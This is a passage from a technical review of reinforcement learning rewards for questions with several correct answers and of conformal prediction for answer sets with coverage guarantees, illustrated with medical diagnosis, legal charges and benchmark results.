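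The rule penalizes a wrong option much more than F1 does, and it gives no extra credit for finding two correct options instead of one. Suppose the model assigns probability 1 to one option being correct and probability q to a second also being correct. Leaving the second out earns 1 − 1.5q on average and including it earns 2q − 1, so including it is better only when q is above 4/7 (about 57%), compared with 50% under F1.

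The rule as written treats an empty answer as incomplete and gives it −0.5, more than any answer with a wrong option. A model that knew nothing would therefore do best by selecting nothing. If all 15 possible answer sets were equally likely, selecting a single option would average −0.63. The trained models score too well to have left many answers empty, but on a hard enough question an empty answer still has a higher expected reward than a guess.

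### Premature confidence collapse

EARS addresses a problem caused by how GRPO compares replies. Suppose that early in training, one reply out of eight selects only option A and the other seven all include option D. The first has a reward of −0.5 and the rest have −1, so the first gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38 each. A perfect reply in its place would also have received +2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in reward size. A few updates like this can settle the model on "A" before it has tried "A, B, C". Li and colleagues call this premature confidence collapse.

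Their remedy changes how GRPO computes the average and the standard deviation. For each reply, a program measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the likeliest next words (the entropy), and averages this over the whole reply. It then ranks the replies from least to most certain and gives each about 61% of the weight of the one before. In a group of eight, the least certain reply gets 40% of the weight and the most certain 1%. The weights become equal again halfway through training. (The published formula would then start to favour the most certain replies, but the description has the effect fading to zero, so the program presumably stops there.)

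Li and colleagues intend this to give uncertain replies more credit, but the formula seems to have a different effect when there is one good reply among seven equally bad ones.

| Weights | Advantage of the good reply | Advantage of each bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (ordinary GRPO) | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Good reply is the least certain | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| Good reply is the most certain | +9.03 | −0.11 |

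A reply with a large weight pulls the average towards its own reward, which shrinks its advantage. An uncertain success is therefore reinforced less than under ordinary GRPO, and a confident one much more. But when the success is confident, the other replies receive almost no penalty, which could let the model keep producing alternative answers for longer. That would fit the training records, where EARS reinforced a larger number of distinct answer sets than GRPO did for the first 1,500 steps.

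EARS also adds a bonus for good reasoning when the final answer is correct. A separate model determines this bonus based on how closely the reasoning resembles that of four stronger models.

### Results on MCTACO and MMLU-Multi

MCTACO contains questions about time and everyday events, such as the one about the pond. MMLU-Multi tests academic knowledge. The figures are the percentage of test questions on which the model selected exactly the right set of answers.

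| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, MCTACO | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Multi | Llama-3.1-8B, MCTACO | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 48.2 | 18.9 | 40.4 |
| Supervised | 71.4 | 58.4 | 61.3 | 47.8 |
| GRPO | 82.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 49.2 |
| GRPO + reasoning bonus | 82.9 | 58.7 | 65.1 | 49.9 |
| GRPO + entropy weights | 87.5 | 60.5 | 78.9 | 52.4 |
| EARS (both) | 89.2 | 62.9 | 79.6 | 54.5 |

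The entropy weights produced most of the gain over GRPO on MCTACO, and the reasoning bonus alone did little. All four reinforcement learning runs used the same three-level rule, so the table cannot show whether that rule is better than F1 or exact match. The gain from supervised training to GRPO is the closest measure of the rule's contribution, and it ranges from 10.8 points for Qwen on MCTACO to 0.8 on MMLU-Multi.

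Some of the smaller differences may be noise. With 1,000 test questions, Qwen's gain of 3.7 points on MMLU-Multi could be due to chance, although Llama also gained, by 5.3 points. As Li and colleagues made the entropy weights fade faster, exact match on MCTACO went from 86.2 to 84.8 and then to 89.2, which suggests that runs can differ by a few points by chance.

A more basic weakness of MMLU-Multi is that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, generated its answer sets from a benchmark with one correct option per question. A score of 62.9% therefore measures agreement with GPT-4o-mini, and a model loses points for correct answers that differ from GPT-4o-mini's.

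The transfer results are also lopsided. After training on MMLU-Multi, Qwen scored 78.5% on MCTACO with EARS and 63.5% with GRPO, both far above the untrained model's 18.7%. Training on MCTACO, where the model learns to pick several plausible events, evidently did little for the academic questions in MMLU-Multi. Qwen scored 51.3% on them with EARS and 48.0% with GRPO, compared with 48.2% before training.

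### When the reward is also the test

The law, protein and multiple-choice experiments show that reinforcement learning works with quite different ways of scoring a set of answers, usually after a round of supervised training. None of them compares two runs that use the same model, data and algorithm and differ only in how they score the answer set.

They also test their models on scores close to the ones they trained on. This is natural, since a trainer rewards what matters, but any flaw in the score then affects both training and testing, so a model that learns to exploit the flaw appears to improve.

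Propagated F1 has such a flaw. Suppose a protein's function is the last in a chain of nine terms that run from general to specific. A reply that stops one level short has eight correct terms and no wrong ones, so it scores 0.94, but it may have missed the only term a biologist wanted. Because Fesser and colleagues use this F1 for both purposes, a protein score of 0.95 doesn't show how many specific functions the model found. Reporting precision and recall for the most specific terms alone would help, and so would a test score that gives specific terms more weight.

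Kang and colleagues did more to check their results independently. Three legal experts judged the reasoning in 800 cases without knowing which system had written it. They found the choice of articles satisfactory in 81% of cases after the full training and in 66% after training on worked solutions alone. Legal collaborators also changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the amount of a drug or the severity of an injury. The fully trained model changed its articles, charge or sentence in the legally expected direction 83% of the time, compared with 61% for the model trained on worked solutions alone. Neither test uses the reward formula, so the improvement in legal judgment is probably real, but it is unknown how much the set score contributed.

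## Rewarding hits in a list of fixed length

F1 and Jaccard let the model choose how many answers to list. Puri and colleagues take that choice away. In their method, Multi-Answer RL, the model reasons once and then writes exactly K different answers, and its reward is the number of hits. A list of three diagnoses with two hits earns 2, whatever the third entry is. (A version of the paper appeared at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, as *Escaping the Mode*.)

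The method gives no reward to a reply that repeats an answer. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the method as a baseline but instead scores each repeat as zero and keeps the credit for the rest of the list.

### Which answers get on the list

The expected number of hits is the sum of the probabilities that each entry is acceptable, so the best list contains the K most probable answers. For the patient with four possible diagnoses, at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the best list of three averages 0.90 hits. Under F1, a kidney stone with a 30% chance belonged on the list as a hedge, but a rioting charge with the same chance of applying alongside murder did not. Under the hit-count reward, each adds 0.30 expected hits.

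What a full reward requires depends on how K compares with the number of right answers.

| Right answers | Answers listed | Effect of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | The ordinary 1-or-0 reward |
| One | Several | 1 if the right answer is anywhere on the list |
| Several | No more than the number of right answers | Every entry must be a hit |
| Several | More than the number of right answers | The list must contain the whole reference set, plus filler |

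The second row matches a common measure called pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is right. Researchers usually compute it from separate replies, which can repeat each other. If a model gives this patient one diagnosis per reply and it is always appendicitis, three replies include the true disease 40% of the time. If the model gives each disease as often as it occurs, this rises to 64%, and the best possible mix reaches 65%. A single reply with three different diagnoses reaches 90%, because the model generates each diagnosis with the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them.

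When several answers can be right together, the hit-count reward and pass@K no longer always favour the same list. In the question about the three largest cities in Georgia, the asker means the US state 60% of the time. A list of three American cities averages 1.8 hits but gives 40% of askers no correct answer. A list of two American cities and Tbilisi averages 1.6 hits and gives every asker at least one. The hit-count reward is therefore higher for the first list, and pass@3 is higher for the second. *Vector Policy Optimization* trains on the best score in the list instead of the sum, which would also favour the second list.

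### Three diagnoses per patient

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 25,000 simulated patients from DDXPlus, whose reference sets come from a rule-based system. They set K to 3 and made one pass through the data, sampling 32 replies per patient. For comparison, they trained the same model to give one answer and sampled it three times per patient.

The researchers ran the same comparison on questions from HotPotQA, a trivia dataset that supplies ten paragraphs with each question. Two of the paragraphs contain the evidence, and they removed one or both, so the model often has to guess. Each question still has one right answer. In the table, the token counts cover all three answers. For the model that gives one answer per reply, first-answer accuracy is the accuracy of a randomly chosen reply.

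| Training and output | DDXPlus: hits | Tokens | First answer right | HotPotQA: hits | Tokens | First answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, list of three | 0.31 | 1,131 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1,265 | 0.17 |
| Single answer, three replies | 0.62 | 1,191 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1,466 | 0.19 |
| Single answer, then asked for a list | 0.67 | 695 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 551 | 0.17 |
| List of three | 0.79 | 677 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 544 | 0.19 |

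On DDXPlus, list training raised hits from 0.62 to 0.79 and cut tokens by 43%, but lowered first-answer accuracy from 50% to 42%. Just asking the single-answer model for a list (third row) accounted for nearly all of the token reduction and all of the drop in accuracy. Training on lists then added 0.12 hits, about two-thirds of the total gain.

The reward does not train the model to recover the lost accuracy, because a list earns the same number of points in any order. A doctor who reads only the first answer would be better off with the single-answer model.

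The lists are also more varied. The researchers collected 30 answers per patient from each model. Ten lists of three contained about eight different diagnoses, while 30 single replies contained about four. For one patient, Puri and colleagues found only three different diagnoses in the 30 single replies. The lists also included more correct diagnoses.

On HotPotQA, hits rose from 0.17 to 0.27 with no loss in first-answer accuracy. The 0.17 baseline is slightly odd, because a single reply was right 19% of the time and three replies should contain the right answer at least that often. The gain over the single-answer model that was asked for a list was only 0.04.

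Programming problems gave the best result. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, hits per list of three rose from 0.98 to 1.35, tokens fell from 512 to 235, and first-answer accuracy rose from 0.29 to 0.49. These gains look larger because the baseline, a model trained on single answers, was weak. Its first-answer accuracy was lower than that of the untrained model, which reached 0.34 when asked for a list.

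### Counts and shares

Puri and colleagues use "coverage" sometimes for a hit count and sometimes for a share of the list. The figures in the table above must be hit counts, because a share of 0.27 would mean that 81% of the HotPotQA lists contained the right answer, and fewer than 30% did.

To test the effect of list length, the researchers trained a separate DDXPlus model for each K from 2 to 5. Coverage here is a share, so multiplying it by K gives the number of hits.

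| K | Reported coverage | Hits | Wrong entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.56 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 2.04 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 2.60 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 3.10 | 1.90 |

Going from two diagnoses to five adds about 1.5 hits and 1.5 wrong entries, so an extra entry is right about half the time.

Lists of three have 0.79 hits in the main comparison but 2.04 here, possibly because the main comparison counted only the disease the simulated patient has, while the experiment on list length counted every disease on the patient's differential diagnosis. That would also explain why first-answer accuracy is as low as 0.42 on a dataset where a reference set can contain nine diseases. The paper mentions no such difference, so this is a guess. Comparisons within each experiment are still informative, but the 0.79 doesn't show how many entries on a list a doctor would find reasonable.

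### Adding a confidence to each answer

A second version of the method has the model state a confidence with each answer and subtracts a penalty for inaccurate confidences, called the Brier penalty:

reward = hits − average of (confidence − result)²

The result is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. For the man with a fever who was coughing up blood, the model listed pulmonary embolism at 45%, pneumonia at 35% and tuberculosis at 20%. Only the last two are in his reference set. The squared gaps between the three probabilities and their results average 0.42, so the reward is 2 − 0.42 = 1.58.

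Damani and colleagues, who introduced the single-answer version, considered whether such a penalty would lead a model to give an answer certain to be wrong, with a confidence of zero, which would avoid the penalty but earn nothing. In a list of three, a diagnosis with a 30% chance of being correct adds 0.30 to the expected reward for hits and loses 0.07 to the penalty if its stated confidence is accurate, for a net gain of 0.23. The best list therefore still contains the K most probable answers, now with accurate confidences.

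Puri and colleagues measured set calibration error, the typical gap between the stated chance that a list contains at least one hit and how often such lists do. The table gives this error for models trained with and without the penalty. The last two columns give the calibration error of the first answer alone, for models trained with the penalty.

| Dataset | Set error without penalty | Set error with penalty | First answer, list | First answer, single-answer model |
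|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| HotPotQA | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| MBPP | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

On DDXPlus, the confidences became accurate on average, and hits fell by only 0.02. On HotPotQA, the method largely failed. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, which implies that the right answer is always on the list, but it was there only about a quarter of the time. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a strong tendency from earlier training that reinforcement learning did not overcome.

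If the set error of 0.44 and the hit rate of 0.27 come from the same questions, the total confidence averaged at most 0.71, so the habit can't have appeared in every reply. The reward may also be part of the problem, because it adds up the hits but averages the penalties. Stating 50% instead of 19% for an answer with a 19% chance of being correct lowers the expected reward by about 0.10 in the single-answer version but by 0.03 in a list of three. The incentive to state accurate confidence is therefore weak compared with the whole point for a hit.

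Another method adds an option for the leftover probability. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, ask the model for all plausible answers plus "None of the above", with confidences that must add up to 1. A tendency to make confidences sum to 1 then does no harm. In tests without any training, removing "None of the above" raised the calibration error of Qwen3-4B on open questions from 0.33 to 0.50. For GPT-4.1, a more capable model, the error rose only from 0.10 to 0.13.

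The advantage remained after reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-4B, the error on open questions was 0.25 when the model stated one answer and one confidence, 0.15 when it gave two guesses, and 0.09 when it gave a full distribution. Accuracy was about the same in all three. The questions included ordinary HotPotQA questions. Wang and colleagues measured the confidence of the top answer only, so it is unknown whether the method would also fix the confidences of answers further down a list.

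### Padding, and whether confidences can remove it

The hit-count reward does not penalize wrong entries. It doesn't need a penalty to keep lists short, since their length is fixed, but the model has to add filler whenever the length K exceeds the number of right answers. If the two appropriate tests for the patient with abdominal pain are a blood count and a urinalysis, a list of three must include a wrong entry. The reward is the same whether that third test is harmless or dangerous.

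The problem would be worse in law, because the Chinese criminal cases that Kang and colleagues used to train JPO average 1.04 articles each. A model that listed three articles per case would have a precision of at most 0.35. K can also be too small. If the reference set has nine diseases, a list of three has a recall of at most 1/3.

In principle, a user could trim the list by dropping every entry below some confidence. This works only if right entries have higher confidences than wrong ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. A model that gave every patient's first diagnosis a confidence of 43% would be perfectly calibrated if 43% of first diagnoses were right, but its confidences wouldn't help anyone decide which diagnoses to trust.

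The DDXPlus model did only slightly better than if it had always stated the same confidence. In the version with confidences, its first answer was right 43% of the time, so always stating 43% would give an average squared gap between confidence and correctness of 0.43 × 0.57, or 0.245. The trained model's gap was 0.24. For all three entries together, one constant confidence would give 0.19, and the model's gap was 0.18. On the other two datasets, the model did worse than a constant. Its gap was 0.22 against 0.15 for first answers on HotPotQA, and 0.38 against 0.25 on MBPP.

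The confidences for the man who was coughing up blood show how trimming can go wrong. A cut-off of 25% would remove tuberculosis, which is in his reference set, and keep pulmonary embolism, which is not. Puri and colleagues did not test trimming, and their figures suggest that it would do little more than drop the last entry from most lists. (A cut-off with a guaranteed coverage rate requires conformal prediction.)

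### One answer per reply, many replies

A trainer can also reward a group of replies for covering the right answers between them. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) do this for hospital records in *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction*. Given a patient's earlier visits, a 1.7-billion-parameter model predicts the diagnoses doctors will record at the next visit. During training, it writes 16 replies, each with its own reasoning and one diagnosis. It names the diagnosis with a short code built from special vocabulary entries, the "medical tokens" of the title.

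A correct reply earns 1 divided by the number of replies that name the same diagnosis. The group's rewards therefore add up to the number of different correct diagnoses. Sinha and colleagues use a similar division to keep a model from settling on one accepted answer.

Suppose heart failure and hypertension are both correct, and that eight of the 16 replies name heart failure, one names hypertension and seven are wrong. Each heart failure reply earns 1/8, the hypertension reply earns 1, and the average reward across all 16 replies is also 1/8. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces the hypertension reply and neither reinforces nor discourages the heart failure replies. If 12 replies named heart failure instead, each would earn 1/12, below the average of 1/8, and training would make a correct diagnosis less likely.

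If all 16 replies name heart failure, they all earn the same score and the model learns nothing, so this reward can't bring back an answer that the model has stopped giving. The researchers therefore add a supervised term. They take the reasoning from each reply, replace the diagnosis with one from the reference set, and train the model to produce it, rotating through the whole set.

The table shows results on MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records. Recall is the share of recorded diagnoses that appear in the model's top 30, and weighted F1 is computed for each diagnosis and then averaged.

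| Training | Recall in top 30 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.5% | 23.6% |
| 1-or-0 reward | 34.7% | 18.9% |
| Divided reward | 40.3% | 25.4% |
| Divided reward + supervised term | 46.0% | 27.6% |

The second and third rows differ only in the reward, which makes this a cleaner test than the law and protein experiments. With the 1-or-0 reward, the average number of different correct diagnoses per 16 replies rose to 2.86, then fell to 1.52 by step 100. With the divided reward, it was 2.89 at step 100. But the divided reward raised recall by only 0.8 points over the starting model, far less than the supervised term added, so its main benefit was preventing the damage that the 1-or-0 reward did.

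Neither reward teaches the model how many diagnoses to give. At test time, the model ranks diagnoses after each of several chains of reasoning, and a program merges the rankings and cuts the merged list to the length the user wants. This avoids forcing a short list on a patient with many conditions, but it uses several chains of reasoning, whereas Puri and colleagues use one.

### Long lists whose later entries are hard to find

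Some questions have dozens of answers, and the first few are much easier to find than the rest. *SPADER* (Shi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of listing every site with a successful orbital launch in 2021. A search model quickly finds Kennedy Space Center and may stop before it finds Kourou, but a plain hit count gives one point for each.

SPADER gives a reward for each correct answer found during a search, on top of an F1 reward for the final list. Each new answer earns 1 + 4/n, where n is the number of parallel runs that found it. With eight runs, an answer that all of them found earns 1.5, and one that a single run found earns 5. The trainer subtracts a fixed penalty for each search and divides by the size of the reference set. The model chooses the length of its final list, so it doesn't have to pad the list, and wrong entries lower the F1 reward.

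On QAMPARI, a dataset of questions with many answers, SPADER raised the set F1 of Qwen3-8B to 0.343, compared with 0.317 for the best competing method and 0.226 for ordinary GRPO. Most of its lead over the best competitor came from higher precision (0.474 against 0.429), while recall was only slightly higher (0.312 against 0.304). With Llama3.1-8B, the difference in recall was larger (0.340 against 0.290). On QUEST, the hardest of the four datasets, SPADER with Qwen had almost the same F1 as the best competitor and lower recall.

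Removing the bonus for rare answers cut F1 on QAMPARI from 0.343 to 0.239. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the bonus keeps the model looking for obscure answers. But removing it also lowers the reward for a unique find from 5 to 1 while the penalty for a search stays the same, which weakens the incentive to search for any answer, rare or not. On Mintaka, another of the datasets, the model without the bonus scored 0.373, below the 0.404 of an untrained model prompted to search. They did not run a fairer comparison, which would raise the flat reward to make up for the missing bonus.

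## Answer sets with a guaranteed coverage rate

A model's stated confidences are often too inaccurate to show how many right answers a cut-off would remove from a list. Conformal prediction sets the cut-off using the model's results on questions with known answers, and guarantees how often later answer sets will contain the right answer. The model needs no further training. The usual form, split conformal prediction, works for any question with a fixed list of options, such as a multiple-choice exam question or a diagnosis from the 49 diseases in DDXPlus.

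### Nine patients and one threshold

The procedure has four steps:

1. Give every option a score that is high when the option looks wrong. The simplest score is 1 minus the model's probability for that option.
2. Take questions that the model did not train on (the calibration questions) and collect the scores of their right answers.
3. Sort these n scores from low to high. If α is the permitted error rate, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
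4. For a new question, list every option whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a hospital has nine earlier patients with confirmed diagnoses, and the model gave their true diseases these probabilities:

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Score | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

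With a permitted error rate of 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.72. For the patient with four possible diagnoses, the scores are 0.60 for appendicitis, 0.70 for a kidney stone, 0.80 for a urinary infection and 0.90 for a bowel infection. The answer set therefore contains appendicitis and a kidney stone.

At a permitted error rate of 10%, the threshold moves to the ninth score, 0.92, and the list includes all four diagnoses. At 5%, the threshold's position is 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There is no tenth score, so the procedure has to list every option for every patient.

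With this score, the list includes every answer whose probability reaches a fixed cut-off (here 0.28). Sadinle and colleagues derived the same kind of rule for producing lists with the shortest average length. If no answer reaches the cut-off, the list is empty and counts as a miss.

### Why the guarantee holds

If the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, the answer set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. Exchangeable means that every order of the questions is equally probable, as it is when a hospital picks all ten patients at random from the same population.

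The proof is short. Imagine adding the score of the new patient's true disease to the other nine. Since every order is equally probable, this score is equally likely to be the lowest of the ten, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. The true disease is on the list whenever its score is no higher than the eighth smallest of the other nine, which happens when it ranks among the lowest eight of the ten. The chance of that is 8/10. (Ties can only raise it.)

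*Multi-Scale Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives an equivalent rule that tests one option at a time. The rule adds the option's score to the nine calibration scores and keeps the option if more than 20% of the ten scores are at least as high as its own. Three of the ten scores (0.70, 0.72 and 0.92) are at least as high as the kidney stone's, so the rule keeps it. Only two, or exactly 20%, are at least as high as the urinary infection's, so the rule drops that option.

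The 80% is an average over both the new patient and the choice of calibration patients, as *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) points out. A hospital that happens to pick nine easy patients gets a threshold that is too strict, and its coverage rate will stay below 80% for as long as it uses that threshold. The long-run coverage rate of a threshold from nine patients follows a Beta(8, 2) distribution, by the formula in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025). The average of this distribution is 80%, but about one such threshold in five would cover less than 70% of later patients. With 999 calibration patients, the rate would nearly always fall between 77% and 83%.

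### Why set size matters

The proof assumes nothing about the quality of the scores. If a program gave every option a random score, its sets would contain about 80% of the options, and the right answer about 80% of the time. Listing every option meets any target. In *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction*, a study of spine scans, one method reached 100% coverage by listing all four severity grades for every patient. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) concludes that performance is measured by the size of the sets, since the procedure guarantees coverage.

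Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B, on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions, most with four options. The makers of Jais-adapted-7B adapted it for Arabic. The table shows results for a 90% coverage target, averaged over 100 random splits of the questions into calibration and test sets.

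| Model and language | Accuracy of top option | Coverage rate | Share of options listed | Sets with one option | Sets with all options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 90.5% | 63% | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 90.1% | 78% | 5% | 40% |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 90.2% | 86% | 1% | 55% |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 90.0% | 89% | 0.2% | 67% |

The coverage rates are almost the same, but some sets are more useful than others. On Arabic questions, Jais barely beats random scoring, which would require listing 90% of the options. The two languages have different exam questions, so the table doesn't measure the effect of language. A higher target requires larger sets; for Qwen in English, the average set grew from 1.85 options at a target of 80% to 2.51 at 90% and 2.96 at 95%.

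Correcting the models' overconfidence did not shorten the answer sets. For Qwen in English, rescaling the probabilities cut the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.39 to 0.07, but the average set stayed at 2.51 options. To produce shorter sets, a model has to be better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both of these models are weak by current standards.

Other medical and scientific tests show much the same pattern:

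- Ke, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, scored options by how often a model chose them in repeated attempts, which also works for models that do not reveal their probabilities. Four models on three exam benchmarks kept to the permitted error rates, and the sets shrank as the permitted rate rose.
- *MRC-Net* identifies plant diseases from photographs. Coverage rates on three datasets were between 89.7% and 90.8%. On two of the datasets, the average set held about one disease. On the third, where the model's first choice was right only 38.9% of the time, it held 2.68.

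*Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Kotla and Kotla, 2025) reports the smallest sets relative to the number of options. The task was to predict the next token from a small model's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. A standard score gave sets of 847 tokens on average. Removing tokens that the model practically never uses and sharpening the probabilities reduced this to 4.3, with a coverage rate of 89.7%. But sharpening alone gave a coverage rate of 76.4%. With 3,000 calibration questions and a correctly set threshold, coverage would not fall that far below 90% whatever the score, so that run must have departed from the procedure. This makes the 4.3 figure less certain too.

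Some studies report how often a set contains the right answer when the model's first choice is wrong. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), which covers cancer classification, reports a rate of 79.7%. That rate follows largely from the coverage target. If a model is right half the time and its sets reach 90% coverage, the sets must contain the right answer in 80% of the cases it gets wrong, provided that they always include its first choice. By the same arithmetic, Qwen's English sets contain the right answer for 78% of its errors, and they do so by listing most of the options.

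### Coverage on average, not for each patient

The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all questions. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients are easy to diagnose and 10% are hard. If the answer sets contain the true disease for 95% of the easy patients and 45% of the hard ones, the overall coverage rate is 90%. A disease that affects one patient in a hundred could be missing from every set without much effect on this average.

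In the same example, if hard cases come to make up half of the patients, the coverage rate falls to 70%, though neither the model nor the threshold has changed. The new patients are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The drop can also be small. When Kotla and Kotla applied a threshold from one collection of texts to another, the coverage rate fell from 89.7% to 88.4%.

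Mariya found sizeable gaps in coverage between subjects. With a target of 90%, Qwen's coverage rate ranged from 81% (microbiology) to 96% in English, and from 78% (surgery) to 96% in Arabic. The surgery figure is based on 128 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

Short answer sets are no more reliable than longer ones. When Qwen listed a single option, it was right 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic, both below the 90% target. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) criticises studies that treat one-answer sets as especially trustworthy, because conformal prediction gives no separate coverage guarantee for them.

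Conditional coverage is the stronger property that the rate holds for a particular kind of case. As Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Procedure*, no method can guarantee exact coverage for every possible input without strong assumptions about the data. But a method called Mondrian conformal prediction can guarantee coverage for groups chosen in advance. For example, the hospital could sort its calibration patients by age and compute a separate threshold for each age group.

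Setting a separate threshold for each group takes more data. For a permitted error rate of 1%, each group needs at least 99 calibration cases, because with fewer the procedure has to include every possible answer. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) had a similar shortage of data when it tried to certify limits on severe errors in medical imaging. It could certify an overall limit of 5% for two image collections, but could not certify 1% for any. Certifying 1% would have required more severe cases than the collections held, even if there had been no errors.

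### When several answers are acceptable

If a question has several right answers, "the set contains the right answer" can mean at least three things: the set must contain at least one right answer, it must contain all of them, or the average share of right answers it misses must stay below a limit. Controlling an average in this way is called conformal risk control.

Suppose nine earlier criminal cases each have two applicable sections of the penal code, and the model gives each section a separate probability of applying, so the probabilities need not add up to 1.

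| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More obvious section | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Less obvious section | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Each target gives a case a loss between 0 and 1. For "at least one", the loss is 1 if the list contains neither section. For "all", it is 1 if either section is missing. For the average share, it is the fraction missing, so one missing section out of two costs 1/2. The rule, which Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) use in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* for free-text answers, is to choose the strictest cut-off for which

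(total loss on the calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With nine cases and α = 20%, the total loss can be at most 1. For the killing over the footpath, suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.95 to section 302 (murder), 0.55 to 147 (rioting), 0.36 to 506 (criminal intimidation) and 0.24 to 447 (criminal trespass).

| Target | What the cut-off may miss in the nine cases | Cut-off | Answer set |
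|---|---|---|---|
| At least one section listed in 80% of cases | Both sections in one case | 0.74 | 302 |
| At most 20% of sections missing on average | Two sections in total | 0.33 | 302, 147, 506 |
| All sections listed in 80% of cases | One or both sections in one case | 0.20 | 302, 147, 506, 447 |

The same model, data and error rate give lists of one, three and four sections. The shortest list omits rioting, which applies, and the longest adds two sections that are not in the reference set.

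The "+ 1" in the rule counts the new case as a loss of 1, as if its list missed every acceptable answer. Suppose instead that the new case's answers were known, and we chose the strictest cut-off that kept the average loss over all ten cases at or below 20%. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new case's expected loss at that cut-off would be at most 20%. The actual rule counts the largest possible loss for the new case, so its cut-off is never stricter than this one. Its list is therefore at least as long and misses no more answers, so the expected loss is also at most 20%.

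The right target depends on the use. A scientist who needs a hypothesis to test may need only one correct explanation, while a prosecutor wants every charge that applies. Including every correct answer gets harder as the reference set grows. A protein in Fesser and colleagues' data has about 27 correct terms. If each had an independent 99% chance of being on the list, all 27 would be there only 76% of the time. A limit on the average share of terms missed is easier to meet, but the lists for some proteins may then miss many terms.

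Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles*, use a compromise in which the set must contain at least a chosen fraction of the relevant items, with a chosen probability. The items are passages in documents from seven datasets, one of which consists of legal contracts. They calibrated with 100 documents per dataset. At the same coverage rate, averaging several scores based on worked examples removed more irrelevant text than using hand-written instructions for judging relevance. In the best case, it left about half as much text.

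Little else has been published for law. Selecting passages from a contract is a different task from listing the statutes or charges that apply to a set of facts, and coverage rates and set sizes for listing statutes or charges are hard to find. The court datasets could be used to measure them, since the procedure needs only a model's scores and a few hundred cases with known statutes.

### When the calibration answers are in doubt

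The guarantee covers the recorded answer, whether or not it is true. If one pathologist labelled each calibration slide, a coverage rate of 90% means that, for 90% of slides, the set contains the label that pathologist would have given. A second pathologist may disagree. The two legal experts in Floro and colleagues' study agreed on only two-thirds of the difficult passages, so a set calibrated on one expert's labels would carry no guarantee for the other's.

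Wrong labels also tend to make sets longer. Suppose the third of the nine earlier patients had the wrong disease on file, and the model had given that disease a probability of 0.03. That patient's score would rise from 0.20 to 0.97, and the eighth smallest score would rise from 0.72 to 0.92. The patient with abdominal pain would then get all four diagnoses instead of two. With hundreds of calibration patients, a single error would hardly matter, but a steady share of errors would have a similar effect.

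If several experts have labelled each question, a trainer can treat all their answers as the reference set and choose one of the three targets. With DDXPlus, the trainer would have to calibrate on either the disease each simulated patient has or the rule-based system's list.

An answer set can also contain the right label without matching expert opinion. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared answer sets for images of cervical cells with the labels that several experts had given each image. Three conformal methods, tested on three models, reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones. Coverage alone would not have revealed this, because extra classes never lower it.

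### Do people decide better with these sets?

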